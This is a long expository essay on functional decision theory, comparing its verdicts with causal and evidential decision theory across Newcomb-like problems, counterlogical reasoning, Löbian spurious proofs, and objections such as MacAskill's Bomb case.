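Paying costs (1 − *p*) × $1,000 more and prevents nothing. An FDT agent refuses.

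Suppose that *p* is 1%, and take 1,000 agents who would pay and 1,000 who would refuse. On average, ten houses in each group have termites. The predictor writes to the 990 payers without termites, who lose $1,000 each, and to the ten refusers with termites, who lose $1,000,000 each. Among agents who receive letters, the payers are much better off. But both groups lose the same amount to termites, and the payers lose another $990,000 in blackmail payments. The evidential agent in effect compares only the agents who receive letters, so it credits paying with a difference that comes from how the predictor chooses recipients.

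A causal agent also refuses. She knows that paying won't remove any termites, so it would just cost her $1,000, however likely she thinks they are. If she has termites and imagines having paid, she pictures the same letter and the same termites, which would mean that a perfect predictor had made a mistake, whereas an FDT agent imagines that the letter would never have arrived.

The tickle defence does not help EDT here, because an evidential agent pays even if she knows exactly what she wants and what she is going to do. This makes XOR blackmail better evidence against EDT than the smoking lesion. But it is evidence only against an evidential agent who chooses after the letter arrives. If she chose a policy beforehand, she would refuse, because her choice would give her no evidence about termites.

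An FDT agent pays some blackmailers. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a blackmailer who can start a program that will publish damaging information, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent sends her $1,000. She starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay, but she sometimes mistakes an agent who would refuse for one who would pay. A policy of paying costs $1,000 every time, while a policy of refusing costs, on average, $1,000,000 multiplied by the rate of such mistakes. An FDT agent therefore refuses if the rate is below 0.1% and pays if it is higher. Causal and evidential agents pay regardless of the rate, because the program is already running when they choose.

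### Counterfactual mugging

In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), paying gets the agent nothing, whereas the hitchhiker who pays has been rescued. Omega, a perfect and honest predictor, has tossed a fair coin that came up tails, and it asks the agent for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The agent learns of this arrangement only after the toss.

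Causal and evidential agents refuse to pay, because they know that the coin has landed tails and that paying would cost them $100 while refusing would cost nothing. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares do not discuss this case, but under their formula the agent pays. It sets its output on tails without conditioning on tails, and its graph has an arrow from that output to what Omega would have done on heads.

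FDT's two direct ancestors differ here. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, updateless decision theory recommends paying, while timeless decision theory's answer seems undefined. The difference is unsurprising, since an agent following timeless decision theory conditions on what it has seen.

Nesov rules out some easy reasons for paying by stipulating that the agent will never meet Omega again and that the coin is deterministic, so there is hardly any branch of reality in which it came up heads. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky thinks most people would pay if Omega regularly made them such offers. A causal agent might pay too if it expected to be rewarded in later rounds.

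A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent initially gives probability *n* to meeting No-mega and 1 − *n* to meeting Omega. The policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − *n*) × $4,950, and refusing is worth *n* × $10,000, so paying is better only if *n* is below about 33%. An FDT agent keeps using its initial *n* even after it meets Omega. Its choice therefore depends on the probability it initially gave to meeting No-mega, and FDT gives no rule for setting that probability.

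### The verdicts compared

| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a copy | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Refrain (disputed) | Smoke |
| Death in Damascus | No stable advice | Stay | Stay |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Transparent Newcomb, both boxes full | Take both boxes | Take both boxes | Take one box |
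| XOR blackmail, letter received | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

The evidential agent in this table conditions on what it has seen and then picks an act. If it had chosen a policy before seeing anything, it would pay the driver, leave the $1,000 in the transparent box, refuse the blackmailer and pay Omega. It would agree with FDT in every row except perhaps the smoking lesion, where the tickle defence might make them agree too. FDT's advantage over EDT in the last four rows therefore comes from not conditioning on observations, and these rows do little to support FDT's special graph. The cosmic ray problem is a better argument for the graph, because the agent observes nothing and EDT still goes wrong.

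The CDT column is also open to dispute. Neal argues that in Newcomb's problem, a predictor could be almost perfectly accurate only by simulating the participant's thoughts. On a functionalist view of consciousness, the simulation would be conscious too, and participants could not tell whether they were the simulation or the original. The simulation's choice of only one box would cause the predictor to fill that box, so a causal agent who might be the simulation would take one box. Neal thinks taking both boxes is correct if the predictor is reliable but well short of perfect. The argument would seem to apply equally to a driver or an Omega who predicts by simulation.

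### An evolutionary simulation

Topper tested CDT and FDT by letting populations of simulated agents evolve. In each generation the agents played 100 rounds of a game. The program then copied 1% of them and removed another 1%, with high earners more likely to be copied and low earners more likely to be removed. It also changed 0.1% to a random type.

One of the games was a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 7 if they cooperate and 4 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. The population of 10,000 began with equal numbers of FDT agents, agents who always cooperated, and agents who always defected, as causal agents would. Before each game, the players received signals about each other's types that were right 90% of the time. FDT agents cooperated only when the signal indicated another FDT agent. Their expected average score in the first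 generation was 6.8 points, compared with 6.1 for agents who always defected and 3.1 for agents who always cooperated, and FDT agents went on to dominate the population.

This result depended on how reliable the signals were. When the signals were right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defected and spread no faster than defectors. FDT agents began to take over at around 65%. They also took over when they started as a small minority, but when Topper turned off mutation, the ratio of defectors to FDT agents stayed at about nine to one.

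In the transparent Newcomb game, the boxes held 10,000 and 1,000 points and the predictor was 99% accurate. FDT agents could expect 9,910 points per round and causal agents 1,100, so FDT agents quickly took over. When Topper set the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy at random, FDT agents took over in three of six runs. If the predictor is too inaccurate to make giving up the smaller prize worthwhile, FDT agents also take both boxes and have no advantage.

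In a third game, each player tried to guess two thirds of the average guess. The population settled at about 78% FDT agents and 22% causal agents. This is weak evidence because Topper programmed the causal agents to ignore one another when estimating the average. Topper describes their behaviour as "perhaps rather shallow".

The simulation illustrates the calculations above but does not test FDT independently. Topper gave the FDT agents the correct dependences from the start, including the assumption that two of them with the same signal would choose alike. The simulation included no evidential agents, and EDT also recommends cooperating with a copy, so the prisoner's dilemma results cannot favour FDT over EDT. The program rewarded agents for their average winnings, and a causal theorist can accept that FDT agents win more on average but deny that this makes their choices rational.

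## Supposing that a function had a different output

The verdicts so far assume that the FDT agent starts with the correct graph. Drawing that graph requires knowing what else would be different if F(*x*) had a different output. Supposing that it did is counterlogical, meaning that the supposition contradicts logic or mathematics. If F(*x*) is "one box", it could not have been "both boxes", just as 6288 + 1048 could not have been anything other than 7336. An ordinary counterfactual, such as supposing that the scribe had bought a green calculator, contradicts only what happened to be the case.

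### What follows from a mathematical falsehood

In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz compares FDT's supposition to a proof by contradiction, in which a mathematician supposes that there is a largest prime and accepts whatever follows until she reaches an absurdity. An FDT agent that reasoned this way about taking both boxes could conclude that the opaque box would be empty, that it would contain a million dollars, and that it would contain a round square.

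The agent therefore has to stop drawing consequences somewhere, and it isn't obvious where. *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, a speculative online essay, lists several ways to suppose that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. If the rest of arithmetic stays in place, subtracting 1048 from both sides leaves 6288 ≠ 6288, and one can go on to derive that no number equals itself. One could instead make a single exception to addition, but then (6288 + 1) + 1047 is still 7336 while 6288 + (1 + 1047) is not, so the sum depends on how the numbers are grouped. Or the numeral "1048" might refer to a different number, in which case only the notation changes.

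Schwarz similarly asks whether, when an agent supposes that FDT gives a different output on one decision problem, FDT's outputs on other problems stay the same. If they can change too, the agent might choose an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another. The agent also presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, which entail that the supposition is false. It is then certain of the axioms but not of what they entail, which violates the laws of probability.

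Pearl's causal graphs don't have this difficulty, because they give each variable its own mechanism, and an intervention can override one mechanism while leaving the others alone. Sums have no separate mechanisms, since the same definition of addition fixes both 6288 + 1048 and 6288 + 1047. No experiment can make a function return a different output on the same input. Ideally, Yudkowsky and Soares would use an operator that takes any mathematical statement and gives the agent's probabilities supposing that the statement is true. They don't know how to define one, so they take the graph as given. They call working out such graphs from observation and experiment "perhaps the largest open problem in the study of functional decision theory", and are not sure that Pearl's framework can accommodate a solution.

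To get around the problem, they also considered having the agent ask what would happen if it used a different decision function, which sounds like an ordinary supposition. But the predictor has modelled the function that the agent actually uses, so the agent would have to imagine the predictor treating that function as if it behaved like the substitute. This brings back the impossible supposition. Schwarz wonders why the agent can't just suppose that it is the kind of agent who takes one box, since such agents are possible. That might be enough for Newcomb's problem, but it is less clear that it would work for a copy in another room, because the supposition leaves open what kind of agent the copy is.

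Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and an FDT agent needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a predictor's guess would change. However, a mathematician can suppose that a conjecture is false because she doesn't know that it is true, whereas an agent may be able to work out what its own output will be.

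### The five and ten problem

Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant represent the agent and its world as two short programs, A and U, which can refer to each other's code. U pays whatever A returns. A spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if A returns 5, U pays *x*, and if A returns 10, U pays *y*". If A finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10. If A searches for long enough, it returns 5, although one would expect it to return 10.

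The explanation uses Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The notation □P means "P is provable". The theorem is that if a system can prove □P → P ("if P is provable, then P is true"), it can also prove P. Let P be the sentence "if A returns 5, U pays 5, and if A returns 10, U pays 0".

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. The agent's search then finds a proof of P. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent returns 5.
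3. U pays what the agent returns, so it pays 5. The part of P about returning 5 is true.
4. The agent does not return 10. In classical logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the part of P about returning 10 is true as well.
5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The agent's proof system has the code of both programs and can follow this argument, so it proves □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P. The agent finds the proof and returns 5.

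Everything the agent has proved is true. It doesn't return 10, so "if A returns 10, U pays 0" and "if A returns 10, U pays a million" are both true. The agent's mistake is to treat such a sentence as a guide to what would happen if it returned 10. Demski and Garrabrant call the agent's proof a spurious proof. Thinking for longer doesn't help the agent, because the proof is valid.

Limited computing power doesn't rule out this kind of reasoning either. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited memory and speed. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that looks for short proofs first and acts on whichever it finds. It takes the $10 in this simple world, but if U did the same thing in a more complicated way, the shortest proof could be a spurious one. Vladimir Slepnev's *An example of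 self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (updateless decision theory) gives a related example. Its agent acts on any valid proof that an act is best, and it fails when a malicious proof searcher gives it a valid but spurious one.

A causal agent, or an FDT agent with the right graph, has no trouble with this problem, because its graph already has an arrow leading to U. But someone has to draw that arrow first. The proof-searching agent tries to derive it from the code, a step that FDT leaves out.

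### Better ways to use proofs

One early repair is called "playing chicken with the universe". The agent first looks for a proof that it won't take some act, and immediately takes that act if it finds one. If its proof system proves only truths, no such proof exists. The argument above now fails at step 2. Even if P is provable, the agent might have found a proof that it won't return 10, and so returned 10. To rule this out, the system would have to prove that no such proof exists. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove that any statement is unprovable in it. The repair works most cleanly when the agent can search without limit. For one proposal in which the agent searches all proofs up to a maximum length, a commenter on *A simple approach to 5-and-10* reports that nobody knows whether the problem comes back.

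Later versions don't use the chicken rule. Modal UDT, named after the modal logic of provability, starts with the best outcome and looks for an act that provably leads to it. If it finds none, it tries the second-best outcome, and so on, and it takes a default act if every search fails. In the five and ten problem, it proves that returning 10 pays $10, and returns 10. It never searches for an act that pays nothing. Because the agent always carries out the act in the proof it uses, the "if" part of the proved sentence is true, and the agent gets the outcome in the "then" part.

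A general theorem also covers problems in which the outcome provably depends only on the agent's act and not on how the agent chose it. For every such problem, adding some true statement to the agent's axioms lets modal UDT get the best available outcome. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a stronger version, in which modal UDT does at least as well as any rival modal theory if its proof system can prove what the rival would choose and get. But the simplest statement to add is a list of what each act leads to, so the theorem assumes much the same thing as FDT does when it starts with a correct graph.

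Without the right axioms, modal UDT can still choose the worse act. Suppose a safe act pays $5. A risky act pays $10, unless the agent's proof system can prove that the agent won't take it, in which case it pays nothing. A program that simply took the risky act would get $10, because a sound system can't prove that a program won't take an act that it does take. Modal UDT with the standard axioms of arithmetic takes the $5, because it proves, by another argument from Löb's theorem, that it gets nothing if it takes the risky act. That conditional is true only because the agent doesn't take the risky act.

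Löb's theorem can also help agents cooperate. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study programs that can read each other's code. One such program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. When two of these programs meet, let Q be the sentence "both cooperate". If Q is provable, each program can prove that the other cooperates, so both do. By Löb's theorem, Q is therefore provable, and they cooperate. Their code need not be identical, and neither would cooperate with a defector. Critch extends this kind of cooperation to agents with limited resources. These programs don't need to decide whether they are computing the same function, but they need to read each other's code and prove things about it. The driver in Parfit's problem can't do this with a human hitchhiker.

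### Probabilities for mathematical claims

An agent could instead treat its own output as uncertain. Standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so an agent that knows its own program cannot be uncertain about its output. Logical induction relaxes this requirement by assigning probabilities to mathematical claims and improving them as it computes more. In a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019), Demski calls logical induction significant progress but says it has not yet produced the counterfactuals that FDT needs. The agent can condition on the claim that its program returns 10, but that makes it more like an evidential agent.

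Demski and Garrabrant doubt that uncertainty is enough. If an agent is 95% sure that it faces the five and ten problem, the spurious proof can still go through within that 95%. If it thinks an act very unlikely, it may associate the act with hardware failure, as the evidential agent does in the cosmic ray problem. They also consider forcing the agent to try each act occasionally, at moments it can't predict. Over many similar games, it would learn what the $10 bill is worth. But it would learn only what happens when it takes an act unpredictably. In their example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer might not foresee a single random theft, so the agent could learn that stealing is profitable. But the interviewer wouldn't hire an agent that stole as a matter of policy.

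In *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, Hoang (2020) proves a limit on agents that are unsure of their own algorithm. Such an agent assigns a positive probability to choosing each option. A choice is bad if the agent's own conditional expectation of reward is higher for another option. Hoang shows that, for some problem with *n* options, any such agent assigns a probability of at least 1 − 1/*n* to making a bad choice.

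The proof uses *n* closed boxes, one of which contains a prize. A predictor knows the probability the agent assigns to choosing each box. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is at most 1/*n*, and the predictor puts the prize in the first such box. The agent knows the predictor's rule and its own probabilities, so it knows where the prize is, but it assigns a probability of at most 1/*n* to choosing that box. With ten boxes, it is at least 90% sure that it will choose a different box.

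Hoang notes that the theorem doesn't apply to AIXI because AIXI's environment can't respond to its uncertainty about its own acts. An embedded agent's environment can. The problem can still have a best policy, however. If an agent's beliefs about its own choice are accurate, it can win at most 1/*n* of the time, which it can achieve by choosing a box at random with equal chances. Even with this policy, it will usually choose a box that it knows to be empty.

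### Which function is the agent computing?

Even if someone worked out how to suppose that a function had a different output, the agent would still need to know which parts of the world depend on its own function. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator identical to a familiar one except that it prints a minus sign exactly when the familiar one doesn't. For 6288 + 1048 it displays −7336. If the minus sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator computes a different function, the negative of the sum, but if the sign marks positive numbers in that country, the two calculators compute the same function in different notations. MacAskill thinks there is no further fact about which description is right. Whether a predictor's simulation computes the agent's function would then also depend on interpretation, and FDT would recommend taking one box on one interpretation and both boxes on another.

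The calculator example alone doesn't establish this. On either interpretation, the foreign display depends on the sum of 6288 and 1048, and anyone who supposed the sum was 7337 would expect to see −7337. In Newcomb's problem, FDT requires the prediction to depend on F, and a simulation that printed "both boxes" to mean "one box" would still depend on F. The notation makes no difference to what the agent should do if the predictor knows how to read it.

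MacAskill's more serious worry is that most accounts of physical computation work by matching physical states to computational ones, and there are many ways to match them. If any matching will do, some part of the US economy might happen to run the agent's algorithm. Supposing a different output would then change the economy too, which has nothing to do with the choice of boxes. Demski agrees that this is one of the main obstacles to a satisfactory account. Demski's replies are that we need such an account anyway, for example to say which organisms are suffering, and that counterfactuals might be subjective in the way that a Bayesian's initial probabilities are. Neither reply tells an agent which matchings to use. (Infra-Bayesian physicalism has its own rule for when the universe runs a program, and builds its counterfactuals from it.)

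The argument over MacAskill's post continued into July 2026. In one defence of FDT, the agent looks for a translation between its own decisions and some process in the world, without needing a definition of when two algorithms are the same. It relies only on translations that it can write down, test and benefit from, and otherwise follows CDT. No one has produced a useful translation between an agent's decisions and the US economy, so the agent can ignore the economy.

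This approach also suggests how an agent might find dependence in data. It can run two processes on many inputs and check whether they ever disagree. It can also test a predictor by telling randomly chosen people, before she studies them, to take one box. If she relies on some superficial trait, her accuracy should fall. Demski suggests that a robot playing repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to learn that it controls the simulation than that the two are causally independent. But all these tests vary the input or the person. The agent wants to know what would happen if the same function gave a different output on the same input, so it has to assume that the pattern it found in the tests also holds in that case.

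### Rough predictors

Most predictors don't run anything like the agent's decision function. In one of MacAskill's examples, Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and the predictor bases her prediction only on the agent's nationality. She could also base it on the agent's past behavior. On the most natural reading of FDT, these predictions are merely correlated with the agent's choice, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill concludes that FDT gives the wrong answer, by its own supporters' standards, in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the problem that motivates it.

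Demski replies that taking both boxes may be right when the predictor's method is this crude. MacAskill responds that the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on the predictor's method. But the argument from wealth does depend on it, because if the predictor fills the box for every Scot, Scots who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more than Scots who take one. Hoang reaches a similar result for evidential reasoning. In his version, the predictor estimates the probability that the player will take one box, and fills the opaque box with that probability. If she knows nothing about the player that the player doesn't know, her estimate matches the player's own. The player's choice is then no evidence about the box, so the player should take both. If the predictor knows enough to be nearly certain of the choice, the player should take one.

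MacAskill also imagines a series of cases. In the first, a lesion-like process influences both the agent's choice and the contents of the box, and in each later case the process is slightly more like a predictor. At some point FDT must switch from recommending both boxes to recommending one, and it seems implausible that a tiny physical change could make this difference. Demski answers that any theory of expected utility will switch when one act's value overtakes another's. Suppose that the agent gives probability *w* to the contents depending on F, with a perfect match if they do. Taking one box rather than both gains $999,000 if they depend on F and loses $1,000 if they don't, so one box is better when *w* is above 0.1%. At the point where the recommendation switches, the two acts have the same expected value, so the agent loses nothing in expectation by choosing either. But *w* is the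 probability that the contents depend on F, so this answer works only if there is a fact about whether they do, and MacAskill doubts that there is one.

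## Objections to following a policy at a known cost

Even if everyone agreed on which parts of the world depend on an agent's function, one could still object that FDT sometimes requires an agent to accept a terrible loss that he can see and could easily avoid. The best-known example is Bomb, from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*.

### Bomb

The last person left in the universe has to take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. The left box is free but contains a live bomb, and if he takes it he will burn slowly to death. A predictor who died long ago simulated him to find out which box he would take. She put the bomb in the left box if the simulation took the right one, and put nothing in it otherwise. She makes one mistake in 10²⁴ predictions. She left a note saying she predicted he would take the right box. He has a happy life, and he knows that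 nobody will ever predict his choices again.

Causal and evidential agents pay the $100. An FDT agent takes the left box. He doesn't condition on the bomb, so he compares two outputs that his function might give when he sees a bomb and the note. Let *D* be the sum of money whose loss he would consider as bad as burning to death. His expected losses are:

Right: about $100

Left: 10⁻²⁴ × *D*

If his output were "right", the predictor would almost certainly have planted the bomb, and he would pay. If it were "left", she would have planted it only if she had mispredicted. He therefore takes the left box unless *D* is more than $10²⁶, which is roughly a trillion times what the world economy produces in a year.

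Following a policy at a known cost breaks MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring, it should take the act that brings the most. MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy this. A principle for near-certainty would serve as well, so the objection holds even if nobody should be completely certain of such things. Even someone who thought there was only a 1% chance that the bomb was real would normally pay $100 to avoid it.

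The principle also forbids paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker and leaving the $1,000 behind when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and full, so anyone who thinks those choices are rational has already rejected the principle. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) insists that the agent and the predictor depend on the same function. This does not answer MacAskill's objection about Bomb, because he grants that dependence and still rejects the choice.

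### Blackmail and procreation

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz considers a man whose indiscretion would ruin him if it became public. A blackmailer demands a single payment of $1. She is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible. The man is certain that he will never be blackmailed again, so refusing would not deter anyone. Schwarz thinks the man should obviously pay. An FDT agent refuses, because people who would refuse rarely receive such demands. Schwarz answers that this is irrelevant to someone who has already received one.

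In the case of the blackmailer who could publish damaging information, FDT recommends refusing only if her mistakes are rare enough, but Schwarz can stipulate that they are. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

Schwarz's second case is meant to show that FDT agents can do worse even by their own standard. A man is deciding whether to have a child. He is sure a child would make him miserable, but he would much rather exist miserably than not exist. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose existing is worth 100 to him, misery would take away 60, and *r* is the probability that his father's choice depended on the same output as his own. For an FDT agent, having a child is then worth 40 and refraining is worth 100 × (1 − *r*), since he might never have been born, so he has the child if *r* is above 0.6.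 A causal agent reasons that he already exists, refrains, and keeps the full 100.

According to *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, Heighn, who defends FDT online, considers this case unfair to the theory. The complaint has some merit. The causal agent does so well because his father followed FDT and his own theory lets him refrain. If every father had chosen as his son would, most causal agents would never have been born, and the case would resemble the transparent Newcomb problem, with existence in place of the million. But Schwarz can reply that nobody's decision theory affects what his father did.

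### A good disposition and a good act

Schwarz describes two ways to compare agents. One is to take a decision problem as given and see what each agent gets from it. By this measure, causal agents do better in Bomb, in the blackmail case, and when they see two full boxes. The other is to also consider which problems an agent ends up facing, as an engineer would when designing an agent to do well over its lifetime. Schwarz grants that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime with FDT, but he doesn't think this makes their individual choices right.

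MacAskill distinguishes evaluating an act from evaluating the disposition or policy that produces it. CDT and EDT evaluate acts directly. In his view, Yudkowsky and Soares mostly defend FDT as a procedure that it would be good for an agent to run, and then call an act rational if it conforms to that procedure. MacAskill prefers Global CDT, which evaluates acts and dispositions separately by their causal consequences. On this view, in Parfit's hitchhiker, it is right to become someone who pays the driver but wrong to pay once in the city.

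Demski, who commented on MacAskill's post, thinks the best procedure should follow the best policy, which should produce the best acts. Causal and evidential agents who could choose a procedure for later problems would often choose FDT over their own, whereas FDT agents would keep theirs. MacAskill replies that the best procedure depends on the world. If people burned FDT agents at the stake, for example, another procedure would be better. He adds that no human brain could carry out the calculations of any of the three theories at every moment.

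Schwarz adds that an engineer could get many of FDT's benefits by changing what an agent that follows causal decision theory cares about. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, two clones each serve one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. A clone who cares about the other's sentence as much as her own would compare the total years served. If the other stays silent, the total is two years if she stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the other confesses, the total is ten either way. Silence is never worse, so she can stay silent without following FDT. Similarly, someone too proud to pay blackmailers will seldom be blackmailed. But this approach changes the agent's preferences, so it doesn't help an agent who wants to know how best to satisfy fixed preferences.

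### How much the odds matter

Demski compares the man in Bomb to a gambler who accepts a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour, loses, and then complains that the bet was irrational. Imagine 10²⁴ people whose policy is to take the left box and another 10²⁴ whose policy is to take the right. On average, one person in the first group burns to death and the rest pay nothing, while nearly everyone in the second group pays $100. Before learning which person they would be, almost anyone would rather join the first group, since people routinely accept much greater risks of death to save much less than $100.

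However, the gambler has already lost when he complains, while the man in front of the bomb can still pay $100 and live. The odds show that the policy had a low expected loss, but the man might still do better by abandoning it now. Schwarz made a related reply to a commenter who argued that FDT agents rarely face the bad cases. He would rather judge decision theories by how they perform over a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about, than by average success across a population, though he admits he cannot prove his test is better.

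This disagreement is partly about what a decision problem includes. Demski thinks anyone who poses a problem should have in mind a way to predictably put agents into it, and should judge agents on how they handle that whole process. Causal and evidential agents treat Bomb as just a choice between certain death and a $100 fee, but for an FDT agent, removing the predictor would make it an entirely different problem.

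MacAskill objects that judging by earlier expectations gives absurd results even without a predictor. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has just found out that he prefers hummus, would still have to order avocado. This objection fails because, as Demski points out, ordering whichever sandwich he turned out to like was already the best policy before he tasted either.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) recasts Bomb as a ransomware attack. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data and demand $100, but she loses money if the company refuses, so she attacks only companies that she predicts will pay. A company that would refuse is almost always safe, but suffers a large loss in the rare case where she predicts wrongly. The post says that critics of FDT judge the decision within that rare case, while defenders judge the policy as a whole. It treats this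 as the old question in game theory of whether to honour a commitment that is no longer beneficial, and doubts that appealing to the word "rational" can settle it. The comparison makes FDT's choice easier to understand, but the extortionist has something to lose, whereas MacAskill's predictor is dead and has no reason to care what the man does.

### Who the agent cares about

Dai noticed that the description of Bomb leaves out what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty left box, it would have taken that box for free. The predictor would then have planted a bomb only by mistake, and what the man does on seeing one would affect only him. In that case even an updateless agent takes the box on the right.

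If the simulation did see a bomb, the man can't tell whether he is the simulation or the original. Suppose he cares only about himself, whichever of the two he is. If he is the simulation, he will stop existing as soon as he chooses, so the choice doesn't matter to him. If he is the original, taking the left box will kill him. He should therefore take the right box. Dai's updateless theory cannot accommodate this preference, because it assigns value to whole histories of the world and cannot mark one person in a history as "me". In effect, it makes an agent care about its copies. Dai presumes that the same is true of FDT, and thinks this is acceptable for an AI but a problem for humans, who plausibly have such selfish values. That counts against the theory on the fourth test, which is whether a theory permits the preferences an agent could reasonably have.

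In *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog tries to remove the man's uncertainty about whether he is the original or the simulation by stipulating that the simulation isn't conscious. The man is conscious, so he knows he is the original. One reader replied that if the man can tell himself apart from the simulation, the difference could affect his choice, and the simulation would no longer predict it reliably. But an unconscious simulation might go through the same steps and falsely conclude that it was conscious.

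### Committing in advance

A causal agent who could bind himself before the prediction would commit to taking the left box, because this would replace a near-certain cost of $100 with a 10⁻²⁴ risk of death. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) suggests that people make one general commitment, as soon as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. They would then make FDT's choices without having to call them rational. In the post's version of Bomb, the man knows that taking the left box is bad for him but takes it out of loyalty to his past self.

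In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz agrees that binding oneself can be rational, but says that someone who has done so no longer makes a decision when the time comes. They carry out a plan like an automaton, so their behaviour is no evidence that a person who was free to choose should do the same.

Commitment also covers fewer cases than FDT. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, makes this point about Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser", who sticks to the plans she has actually made. If she first hears of Newcomb's problem after the prediction, she has made no plan and takes both boxes. Meacham's theory avoids this by having an agent follow the commitments it would have made given its initial beliefs. But whether committing to one box is worthwhile depends on whether the prediction has already happened, and an agent with only its initial beliefs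 doesn't know the date. If it gives a probability below 0.001 to the prediction still being in the future, it won't commit to one box even when the predictor is near-perfect. Greene suggests that FDT, which ignores timing, might solve this problem.

An agent who commits in advance also has to guess which predictors it will meet. In a case that Schwarz calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she predicts that the agent would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge, so agents who would take one box in the original leave with $1,000, and agents who would take both leave with $1,001,000. With perfect predictors, a disposition to take one box gains $999,000 in the original problem and loses $1,000,000 in the Revenge. The disposition is worth having only if the agent is at least slightly more likely to face the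 original than the Revenge.

Schwarz presents this as a case in which FDT agents do worse, but an FDT agent who knew that such demons existed would make the same calculation. Its choice in Newcomb's problem would depend on its initial probabilities, as it did with Omega and No-mega. A commenter on Schwarz's post argued that people often face decisions like Newcomb's problem when they decide whether to trust one another, while demons who punish the trustworthy are rare. That seems right about human life, but it supports only a disposition suited to our world, not the claim that one-boxing is rational in general.

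### If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?

People usually use the argument from wealth to support evidential decision theory (EDT). But Greene points out that EDT agents usually end up as poor as causal agents in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. If wealth is the test, it supports a theory that recommends taking one box in both the standard and transparent versions.

Greene calls such a theory "success-first", meaning that it is justified by how well the agents who follow it do. Greene treats each decision problem as an experiment and asks what the experimenter should vary. In Newcomb's problem, if the experimenter varies the act and holds the contents of the boxes fixed, taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more than taking one. If the experimenter instead varies people's decision theory before the prediction is made, people whose theory recommends taking one box usually get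 $1 million. Both experiments measure causal effects, so on this view a causal theorist could accept one-boxing without changing her mind about causation, as long as she tested decision theories instead of acts.

For an experiment to be a fair test of decision theories, Greene requires that agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited time to think, and that rewards don't depend directly on which theory they follow. The last condition excludes cases where people burn agents at the stake for following FDT. It allows Newcomb's problem, because the predictor pays agents for a predicted act and not for following a theory. Greene therefore rejects the complaint that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, and thinks two-boxers should accept that rational agents end up poorer.

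Wells gives two-boxers a better answer in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, by distinguishing doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. One-boxers usually choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while two-boxers usually choose between nothing and $1,000. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, Chloe, a two-boxer in an imagined debate, similarly objects that one-boxers and two-boxers are being compared despite having different opportunities. A one-boxer can reply that people get the better opportunity because of how they choose. Chloe can accept this and still deny that it bears on what to do once the opportunity has arrived.

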